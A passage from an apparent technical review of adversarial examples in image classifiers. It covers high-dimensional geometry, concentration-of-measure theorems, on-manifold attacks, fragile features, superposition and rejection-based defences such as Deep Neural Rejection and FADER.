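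Salvatore and colleagues use these results to explain adversarial examples. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network assigns exponentially more images to a class than people would. Each class takes up so much of the space that any image is close to every class. They argue that a network cannot become fully robust until its perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as the sets of natural images.

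### Why a random point is close to a high-dimensional set

A simple model quantifies the link between dimension and distance. Suppose a class fills a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the D-dimensional cube of images, and we choose another point in the cube at random. In each direction, the difference between the point and the centre has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

The ellipsoid has no extent in the D − d directions perpendicular to it, so these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Along its own d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, but the ellipsoid reaches a distance of about R towards it, where R is the root mean square of its radii. Salvatore and colleagues therefore obtain

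expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, this is about 509, close to the 512 between two random points. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, the first term is zero and R is about 19.3. The formula then gives about 11, while Salvatore and colleagues report about 50.

A high-dimensional set must also be large to be close to a random point. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would still be at a squared distance of 468. Even a squared distance of 11 is a distance of 3.3, about twice the 1.74 that an attacker can cover with the usual budget of 8/255. The model explains why a large, high-dimensional set is closer to a random point than a low-dimensional one, but not why barely visible changes are enough to reach it.

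### How far the measurements support the explanation

In the strict mathematical sense, every non-empty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network. Confidence changes continuously with the input, so any image with confidence above 0.9 has a small ball of such images around it. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread.

For a standard network, that spread comes mostly from the starting points. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 and, by a rough calculation, a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 450. The measured values of 3,060 and at least 500 are close to these, which shows that the search barely moved the noise before the network became confident. This short distance is more informative than the spread. Across the networks, the average squared distance from noise to the perceptual manifold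 fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds towards zero for the highest-dimensional. Gradient ascent does not always take the shortest route, so the true distances may be smaller. Starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances, which makes the result relevant to adversarial examples.

The comparison between robust and standard networks is less reliable. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many real photographs for a robust network but few for a standard one. A network that is less confident everywhere would have a smaller, more distant perceptual manifold for that reason alone. The searches may also converge on similar images in a robust network and miss other parts of the set,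 in which case the figure of 250 is too low.

The correlation also doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training flattens the scores around the training images. Flatter scores could both protect those images and make a search from noise travel further, even if the dimension itself has no effect on robustness. None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension, and an experiment that lowered it directly would be a better test.

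Paiton and colleagues started from real test images, so their measurements do not depend on noise. When they changed the images by a Euclidean length of 0.25, a conventionally trained network was 1.9% accurate in the direction of the nearest boundary and 10.5% accurate in the tenth perpendicular direction. At a length of 0.5, its accuracy was zero in all ten directions, while an adversarially trained network was 65.4% accurate in the first direction and 87.2% accurate in the tenth.

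Random mixtures of up to 50 such directions usually reached the boundary only a little further out. For the conventional network, however, Paiton and colleagues had to exclude up to 60% of the mixtures because the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range. The errors near an image therefore form broad, connected regions rather than isolated pockets. This is consistent with the idea that wrong classes fill much of the space, but 50 directions out of 3,072 are too few to establish it.

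Robust accuracy depends on how far the boundary is from the data, not on how much volume a class occupies elsewhere. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) gives a theorem for how the share of vulnerable data rises with the attacker's budget. Where the boundary is regular, a small increase in the budget makes proportionally more data vulnerable. The theorem's constants come from the geometry at the data, and the total volume of a class does not appear in it.

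### Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

If high dimension were the cause, adversarial examples might be inevitable for any classifier, however it was trained. Several theorems establish this for particular kinds of data. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half the space.

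Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved such a theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume that the images of class c have a probability density that never exceeds some number U, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean an even spread over the cube. They also assume that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

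1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The exponent here corrects a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found while writing *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier does not assign to c, which is at least half. Extending this part by ε in every direction covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only images in the remaining volume are safe, and because the density is at most U, the probability of drawing one is at most U times that volume. The only property of the classifier that the proof uses is the share of the cube it assigns to c.

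For images spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, so with ε = 1.74 fewer than seven images in a million would be safe. The number of input dimensions does not appear in the formula, but the typical distance between two points grows with its square root. In high dimensions, the required change is therefore tiny compared with the images themselves. The theorem is much weaker when the limit applies to each pixel separately. With a limit of 8/255, it gives no guarantee even for evenly spread images.

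Real classes are far from evenly spread over the cube. If the images of a class avoided only the brightest 1% of the range in each of 3,072 inputs, they would fit into 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the cube's volume. U would then be at least 2.6 × 10¹³, and the theorem would guarantee nothing at ε = 1.74. If the images used only half the range of each input, the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached 26, more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points.

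*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, but natural images might all lie near the centre, in which case the argument would not explain why small changes can alter their class. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions, and give an example of an image class whose robustness has no fundamental link to dimension.

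*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function turns random vectors into images, as in an image generator, instead of assuming that images are spread through the cube. Concentration then occurs among the random vectors, and the images may occupy a tiny part of the cube. This concentration also limits the robustness of every classifier, but the limit depends on how smooth the function is and how many dimensions the random vectors have, neither of which is known for real photographs.

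A robust classifier may be possible when the classes occupy small, well-separated regions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, which shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. The same condition makes U grow exponentially, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues no longer rules out a robust classifier.

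### The 2026 experiments on image resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures that the classifier had to sort by which of ten AI image generators made them. They scaled the same images to different sizes, which changed the number of inputs to the network but not the content.

One way to estimate the volume of a class is to draw the smallest box around its images with sides along the principal components. If the box has volume V and the network has n inputs, then λ = −(ln V)/n measures how fast the volume shrinks as n grows. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially.

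Part of this rise may be an artefact. The calculation needs more images than inputs, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering the originals. That is only slightly more than the 27,648 inputs in a 96-by-96-pixel image, so the calculation underestimates the lengths of the box's thinnest sides. But even at a λ of 0.80, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for changes with a mean square above about 0.25 per input, which means typical changes of half the brightness range. Actual attacks typically needed a mean square of only 0.000001 to 0.0001.

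The theorem therefore does not apply to these images, but networks still became more vulnerable as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three datasets. The table shows how much change was needed to make the most robust network at each resolution misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The mean squared change is in millionths, and the Euclidean lengths are calculated from it.

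| | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Reduction | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Euclidean length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 315 | 56.6 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 71.1 | 3.28 | 22-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Whether the larger images are more vulnerable depends on how one measures the change. The change per pixel fell, making it harder to see, but the total Euclidean length of the change rose because the number of inputs grew 39-fold. For evenly spread data, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that the necessary length would stay fixed, so the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. The measured reductions were all smaller than that. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, by contrast, needed the same change per pixel at both resolutions.

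The figures are also upper bounds, because they come from one kind of gradient attack, and some of the defences compress or denoise the image first, which can make such an attack less effective. But the trend does not depend on those defences. For food, adversarially trained versions of the same architecture were the most robust at every resolution.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how much more an attacker has to change an image to reach a chosen class than to reach any wrong class. Averaged over the target classes, the targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, which is about 1.5 to 2 times the length. Even for the hardest target class in each test, the length was at most 2.5 times as great. Because these attacks started from real images, they are better evidence than samples grown from noise for the claim by Salvatore and colleagues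 that every class is close to every image.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The dimension gap that Haldar and colleagues studied could explain the effect without concentration of measure, since the gap widens as images grow.

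## Adversarial examples on the data manifold, and competing explanations

If adversarial examples come from poor extrapolation, they should be rare among inputs that the data distribution could have produced. Testing this requires knowing where the data manifold lies. Nobody knows that for photographs, so several groups have built artificial datasets whose manifold they know exactly.

### Attacks confined to the manifold

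Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made images of the letters A to J by taking 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters. They attacked classifiers of these images in two ways. A regular attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. An on-manifold attack could change only the numbers z from which a decoder draws the image:

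maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

Stutz and colleagues trained generative networks to act as decoders for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where the manifold is unknown. Each decoder generates images of only one class, so the true class stays the same.

Both attacks found errors, though on-manifold errors were much harder to find. The on-manifold attack made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, while the regular attack's changes looked like noise. When the regular attack altered a letter, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But random changes would be nearly perpendicular too, as in the high-codimension experiments of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell.

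The effect of more training data is better evidence. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of regular attacks hardly changed. An attack budget of 0.3 is large enough that it could hide some improvement against regular attacks, but Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the change to the face images and reached the same conclusion. They regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, which more data corrects. Training on such examples also reduced test error, most clearly where they knew the exact manifold.

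### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found on-manifold errors in a network whose test error was too low to measure. They built a dataset in which one class is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so the codimension is only 1. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along the surface of their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

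They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. For a given μ, the errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere lies close to the equator, and even a small cap reaches nearly that far. Several trained networks came close to the limit, so on this dataset they could become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

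A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still be easy to attack. Its decision boundary is the set where

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

and z is the input after a rotation. The network is right everywhere if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and values that are too high cancel out values that are too low. An attacker can move the point towards a direction in which αᵢ is too high, where nothing cancels the error. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 values were outside the correct range, although the estimated error rate was at most 10⁻¹¹. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were correct.

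Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were "under-sampled". By a standard estimate of the area of a cap, it would take more than 10³¹ training points to put one within a distance of 1 of every point on the inner sphere. The ReLU network therefore had to extrapolate a long way even on the manifold. But the number of points needed depends on the classifier, since 50 million were enough for the simpler network. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own experiments, networks trained on densely sampled circles classified the circles correctly but still had adversarial examples off the circles. Errors can therefore arise from having too little data on the manifold or no data off it.

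The spheres may also be a poor model of images. The ideal boundary lies halfway between them, only 0.15 from each, and the on-manifold errors are no closer than that. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was far more vulnerable than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes the sphere theorem as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

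### A visual task with a known manifold

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a visual task with almost unlimited data. Each image in their SineNet dataset shows a curve drawn from 1,200 random numbers, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the right answer for any curve, including one an attacker has altered. They trained a network on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels.

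| Training | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 98.75 |
| Conventional | On-manifold | 94.8 |
| Conventional | Pixels | 12.86 |
| With added noise | Pixels | 92.84 |

Confining the attack to the manifold cut the loss of accuracy from 86 points to 4. The two attacks' budgets are not comparable, because the on-manifold budget limits changes to the 1,200 numbers and the other limits changes to the pixels. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine on-manifold budgets, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the table shows the result for the most damaging one. Larger budgets often changed the correct label or made the curve easier to classify. A better search might still find more errors on the manifold.

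Adding random noise to the training images reduced the errors under the pixel attack by 92%. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the attack, so the training data now surrounded the manifold.

The location of the errors supports the same explanation. Of the images that the conventional network misclassified without an attack, 53% were very close to the point where the right answer changes, compared with 6% of all images. On-manifold adversarial examples also tended to be borderline, but the pixel attack could make the network fail on almost any image, including ones with an obvious crossing.

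These results are strong evidence that leaving the manifold can cause nearly all of a network's adversarial errors. But Kindermans and Staats note that training with noise had worked much less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even on their own task, doubling the width and height of the images reduced accuracy under attack to 88.52% for the same change per pixel.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

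According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, many of these errors come from something the network has learned correctly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes, with y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average remains positive after the worst permitted change to each input:

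average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Ordinary training teaches a network to use features that help predict the class, whether or not they are robust. If those features include faint patterns in the images, an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for people to notice.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a conventional network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and gave it the label of that class. In one version of the new training set, every label looks wrong to a person. The researchers trained new networks only on these altered images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. The table gives accuracies in percent.

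| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards the next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the CIFAR-10 training set for the last row, every dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The networks did much better, so the small changes to the images must have contained genuine information about frogs.

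Classifier B from the two-feature example shows what would happen if they did not. Its score is x₁ − 5x₂, and x₂ is zero in all natural data. With a budget of 0.4 per feature, the attack moves the positive example (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), which gets a negative label. It moves the negative example (−1, 0) to (−0.6, −0.4), which gets a positive label. A linear classifier trained on such points gives x₁ a negative weight and misclassifies every unaltered point.

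With random labels, the result is misleading because the attack on B also moves x₁ by 0.4 towards the assigned class. A linear classifier that starts with zero weights learns from this shift and classifies every unaltered point correctly, although x₂ still contains no information. Gabriel Goh raised this objection, which he called "robust feature leakage", and showed that it could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Leakage can hardly explain the last row of the table, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

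Goh also noted that the formal definition allows a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one, as in B's score. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that networks trained on the mislabelled images would not have generalised if the fragile features had been of this kind.

In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns, and a new network cannot learn to classify well from them. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from attacks on fragile features. It also confirms that networks can learn from fragile features when the images appear mislabelled.

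Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responded to. A network trained conventionally on the new images reached 85.4% accuracy, which fell to 48.2% under adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25. Training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%. When the images were rebuilt using a conventional network instead, accuracy under attack was only 0.82%, so the rebuilding alone did not produce the robustness. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on which patterns its training data contain.

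### When a fragile pattern lies in a low-variance direction

The extrapolation account and the fragile-feature account can both be true when a useful pattern lies in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose that x₁ averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that x₂ averages 0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier divides each feature's average by its variance to get the weight, so its score is

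x₁ + 200x₂.

A typical positive example, (1, 0.02), has a score of 5. Lowering x₂ by 0.04 changes the score to −3. Like the tilted classifiers of Tanay and Griffin, this classifier relies most on a direction with little variance, since x₂ has 10,000 times less variance than x₁. But overfitting did not cause this tilt, and a classifier that ignored x₂ would make more errors on unaltered data.

The two accounts conflict over directions in which the data never vary. The data can contain no pattern in these directions, so the classifier's response to changes along them must have another source, such as the random initial weights that Melamed and colleagues studied. The mislabelled images show that such responses cannot be the whole explanation for adversarial examples in photographs. The success of noise on SineNet is consistent with both accounts, because noise supplies data near but off the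 manifold and also obscures fragile patterns.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores features. A layer of n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when only a few features are active at a time, because there is then little interference between them.

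An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If feature i has direction fᵢ and its activation rises by δᵢ, the apparent activation of a target feature changes by

Σ δᵢ · (fᵢ · f_target).

If 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising all their activations by 0.1 shifts the target by 0.5. This is the linearity argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

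Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied the share of features active at a time from 100% to 10%. As features became rarer, superposition increased and the networks became easier to attack, except that robustness temporarily improved when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition in networks trained on equally sparse data. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in conventional networks as in robust ones.

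Inputs in this experiment vary in all 100 directions, so a network can be vulnerable even when the data uses every direction, contrary to an account based purely on codimension. But the attack may still move inputs into a region with almost no training data. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, more than 30 are active together in fewer than one in ten million inputs. Such combinations contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so training does little to prevent interference in them. Superposition could therefore be one reason networks extrapolate badly.

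The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet18 image classifiers with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But robust networks may ignore fragile patterns, leaving the autoencoders less to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in these networks directly, so they could not test whether superposition makes the networks vulnerable.

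### Transfer, more data and abstention

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly on transfer. If the errors came only from random initial weights, adversarial examples should rarely transfer, because each network starts with different weights. In the 2,856 low-variance directions of CIFAR-10, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Extrapolation can explain transfer only if something shared, such as the data or the architecture, leads networks to similar answers outside the training data. Serban and colleagues interpret transfer between neural networks and kernel methods as a sign that different algorithms extrapolate similar boundaries.

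Fragile features offer a natural explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the patterns belong to the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50 network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's examples are also consistent with this explanation, since they did not transfer and a new network trained on them did not classify well. Under the superposition account, transfer would require different networks to make similar features overlap, which Gorton and Lewis's experiments did not test.

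None of the three accounts predicts that more data of the same kind will stop off-manifold attacks. On SineNet, increasing the training set from about 33,000 images to 66 million raised ordinary accuracy from 89.35% to 98.75%, but the pixel attack still reduced it to 12.86%. The extrapolation account predicts this because the added images also lie on the manifold. More data would also let a network measure fragile patterns more precisely, but would not train it to ignore them. Superposition depends on the number of units and the sparsity of the features, neither of which changes when the training set grows. More data can, however, reduce on-manifold errors, as the spheres and the letters showed.

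Abstaining on off-manifold inputs requires detecting them, and Kindermans and Staats point out that attackers have broken defences that try to do so. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the manifold accurately. Even a perfect detector would miss on-manifold errors. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on the spheres, nothing could distinguish an adversarial example from any other error. On SineNet, many on-manifold errors were borderline cases, so abstaining on ambiguous inputs might catch some of them.

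Attacks that exploit fragile features can evade a detector even if it uses the exact data distribution. In the example with score x₁ + 200x₂, the attack moves (1, 0.02) to (1, −0.02). The new x₂ equals the negative class's average, and x₁ is two standard deviations from that class's average. About 13.5% of genuine negative examples are at least as far from the average, measured in standard deviations, so a detector that rejected the altered input for its distance would also reject them.

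The superposition explanation suggests detecting adversarial examples by looking for an unusual number of active features. In the last stage of ResNet18, projected gradient descent raised the average count from 126 to 351. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so a detector based on this count would miss most of those attacks. An adaptive attacker could also look for changes that keep the count normal.

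## Rejecting inputs that lie far from the training data

If a classifier errs because an attacker has moved an input into a region with little or no training data, the direct remedy is for the classifier to abstain there. To do so, it needs a score that drops as inputs become less familiar. A ReLU network's confidence is unsuitable because it rises towards 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. A better score came from research on open set recognition, which studies how classifiers can handle kinds of object absent from their training data.

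### Scores that fade with distance

Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, required the probability of a class to fall, or "abate", as an input moves away from the known data into "open space". In the notation of *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), open space is

O = S − ∪ Bᵣ(xᵢ),

where Bᵣ(xᵢ) is a ball of radius r around the training example xᵢ, the union runs over all the examples, and S is a larger ball that contains both the examples and the open space. The aim is to label as little of O as possible.

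With fading scores s₁(x), …, s_K(x), a simple rule achieves this:

choose the class k with the highest score if sₖ(x) > θ, and otherwise abstain.

Suppose that the score sₖ(x) is at most h(r) when the nearest training example of class k is at distance r, and that h falls as r grows. Every input that the classifier assigns to k then lies within a fixed distance of a training example of k, namely the distance at which h drops to the threshold θ. Bendale and Boult (2014) proved in *Towards Open World Recognition* that sums of such scores with non-negative weights can also be thresholded to leave open space unlabelled. A linear score w·x + b, by contrast, grows without limit in the direction of w, so at any threshold the classifier still labels inputs in an unbounded region.

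An SVM with an RBF kernel is a less obvious case, because some of its weights are negative and it has a constant term b. The negative terms only lower the score. If A is the sum of the positive weights and r is the distance to the nearest support vector of the class, the score is at most A · exp(−γr²) + b. When θ is above b, the machine therefore accepts an input only if

r² < (1/γ) · log( A / (θ − b) ).

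With A = 100, γ = 0.1, b = −0.5 and θ = 0, the limit on r is about 7.3. If b is above θ, the machine accepts everything that is far enough away. Fortunately, b tends to be negative when one class is trained against many others. With an exact fit and a kernel so narrow that its value for any two different training points is close to zero, b is the average of the labels. If one class is labeled +1 and 27 others of the same size are labeled −1, b is −0.93.

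### The iCub experiment

iCub is a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects as a person shows and names them. Retraining a deep network on board would take too much computing power. The robot therefore uses a fixed network, trained on ImageNet, to turn each image of 128 by 128 pixels into 4,096 numbers, called deep features. Only the classifier that receives these features learns new objects. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, attacked this system and tried to protect it by changing the classifier alone.

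Melis and colleagues used two sets of objects. The larger had 28 objects, four each of seven kinds such as cups and plates, and the smaller had one object of each kind. The training and test sets each had 100 images per object, which made 2,800 images for the larger set and 700 for the smaller. They compared three classifiers: a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and the same RBF classifier with rejection. Each classifier combined one SVM per object, trained to tell that object from all the others. The version with rejection abstained when none of its SVMs gave a positive score, and the robot could then ask its teacher what the object was.

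Like the 2013 attack of Biggio and colleagues, theirs looked for the most confident error within a budget, here a limit on the Euclidean distance. To cause any error, it minimised

f_true(x) − max f_other(x),

the lead of the true object's score over the best of the rest. To make the robot see a chosen object, it maximised that object's lead instead. Melis and colleagues also confined one attack to the label on a bottle of detergent, as if the attacker had put a sticker on it. The change was then easier to see, but it still fooled the classifier.

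As the perturbation budget grew, the linear and RBF machines lost accuracy at a similar rate, so the RBF machine's fading scores were of little use without the option to abstain. With that option, accuracy declined more slowly in most tests and even rose at small budgets. Melis and colleagues suggest that slight changes to an image push its features into a region without training data, where the machine abstains, and that larger changes push them into a region belonging to another object.

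On the seven-object set, they also tried a stricter threshold, at which each SVM missed a further 5% of the genuine images of its own object. This made the system significantly more robust, but it failed to give the right answer for up to about five more in every 100 unaltered images.

### Blind-spot and indistinguishable examples

Melis and colleagues trace blind-spot and indistinguishable adversarial examples to different parts of the system. Blind-spot examples occur because the classifier assigns an empty part of the feature space to some object. The rejection rule removes this error by redrawing the classifier's boundaries. Indistinguishable examples occur because the network that computes the features gives, for instance, an altered cup features like a plate's. A rule based on those features can't reject the cup without also rejecting genuine plates.

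How easily an attacker can produce indistinguishable examples depends on how far the features move when the image changes. Melis and colleagues changed each training image by a Euclidean distance of 10 and measured the shift in its deep features. Random changes shifted them by 0.022 on average and adversarial ones by 2.386, 108 times as far. If the features had to move by 10 to get from one object's training examples to another's, and these ratios held for larger changes, an attacker would have to change the image by about 42 and random noise by about 4,500.

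This instability defeats rejection at the last layer, because the rule measures how unusual the features are, and a very unusual image can have ordinary features. An altered photograph can lie off the data manifold in pixel space while the network maps it into the middle of a wrong class in feature space. Fading scores even help the attacker. The wrong class's score is highest among that class's own training examples, so raising it moves the image's features toward the region where the rule accepts inputs.

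The two averages show only how far the features move, but the accuracy curves give evidence of where they end up. If abstaining on an altered image counts as correct, accuracy can fall only when the machine accepts altered images as the wrong object, and it did fall at larger budgets. Melis and colleagues conclude that the network itself needs retraining so that small changes to an image cause only small changes in its features.

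The same weakness affects other detectors that rely on the last layer. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), also by Bendale and Boult, measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for each class. It fits a Weibull distribution, which describes extreme values, to the largest of these distances among the training examples, and lowers the probability of a class if the input's distance is near or beyond them. Another method estimates the density of training examples around an input's last-layer features and rejects the input if the density is low. Many detectors that had looked effective failed against attacks designed to evade them.

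### Rejection at several layers

An image's features may look ordinary at a network's last layer but unusual at an earlier one. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, therefore trained an RBF machine on each of three layers. With ten classes, these machines produce 30 scores, from which another RBF machine, the combiner, computes a final score for each class. The system abstains unless the highest final score exceeds θ. An unusual combination of scores, such as a high frog score from one layer and a high lorry score from another, also counts as unfamiliar. Training requires no adversarial examples.

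Sotgiu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained the RBF machines on 10,000 images and tested the system on 1,000. They set θ so that the system rejected 10% of unaltered images. Their adaptive attack minimised the true class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, excluding the option to abstain. An attack that ignores the defence would often produce inputs that the system rejects, which would make the defence look better than it is.

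Under this attack, Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than rejection at the last layer, and both did better than an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method rejected more of the altered images at budgets between 0.1 and 1, but it was less accurate on those it accepted. At larger budgets, both defences failed because the altered images were indistinguishable from training images in every representation the defences used.

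In the accuracy curves, an abstention counts as an error on unaltered images but as a success on altered ones. A system that rejects 10% of its inputs therefore gains about 10 points as soon as the budget is above zero, even if the attack changes almost nothing. This explains part of the rise in accuracy at small budgets that later tests of the same defences also found.

Sotgiu and colleagues' attack may also have been too weak. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on Deep Neural Rejection often got stuck in rejected regions, where the gradient was close to zero. Han and Rubinstein had found the same problem with narrow kernels. Crecchi and colleagues avoided it by computing the gradient from a copy of the defence with a wider kernel. Sotgiu and colleagues had varied the step size to escape these regions but had not used a wider kernel, so their results may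 overstate the method's robustness.

FADER speeds up these defences. An RBF machine has to compare each input with all its support vectors, and training determines how many there are. FADER replaces each machine with a small RBF network but keeps the same rule for abstaining. The designer sets how many reference points the network compares each input with, and training adjusts their positions and widths as well as the network's weights.

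| | Reference points, original | Reference points, FADER | Accuracy on unaltered images, original | Accuracy on unaltered images, FADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, last layer | 736 | 10 | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, three layers | over 11,000 | 560 | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer | about 5,300 | 100 | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, three layers | about 25,600 | about 1,000 | 91.3% | 89.2% |

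These accuracies evidently exclude abstentions, since every system rejected 10% of unaltered images. The fast versions were about as robust as the originals under the adaptive attack with the wider kernel, so ten well-placed reference points can replace hundreds of support vectors on MNIST. The gain is in speed, though, and larger changes still moved images into the region of another class.

### Training the features for rejection

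In all these defences, the network is already trained when the rejection rule is added, so its features need not form compact clusters. Deep RBF networks train the features and the distances together. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, replaced the usual linear last layer with a distance for each class,

dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀ f(x) + bₖ‖,

where f(x) stands for the features and training determines the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ. Their best version measured this distance by adding up absolute values. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance and abstains if that distance is above a threshold T. For each training example with class y, the loss is

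d_y(x) + Σ max(0, λ − dⱼ(x)),

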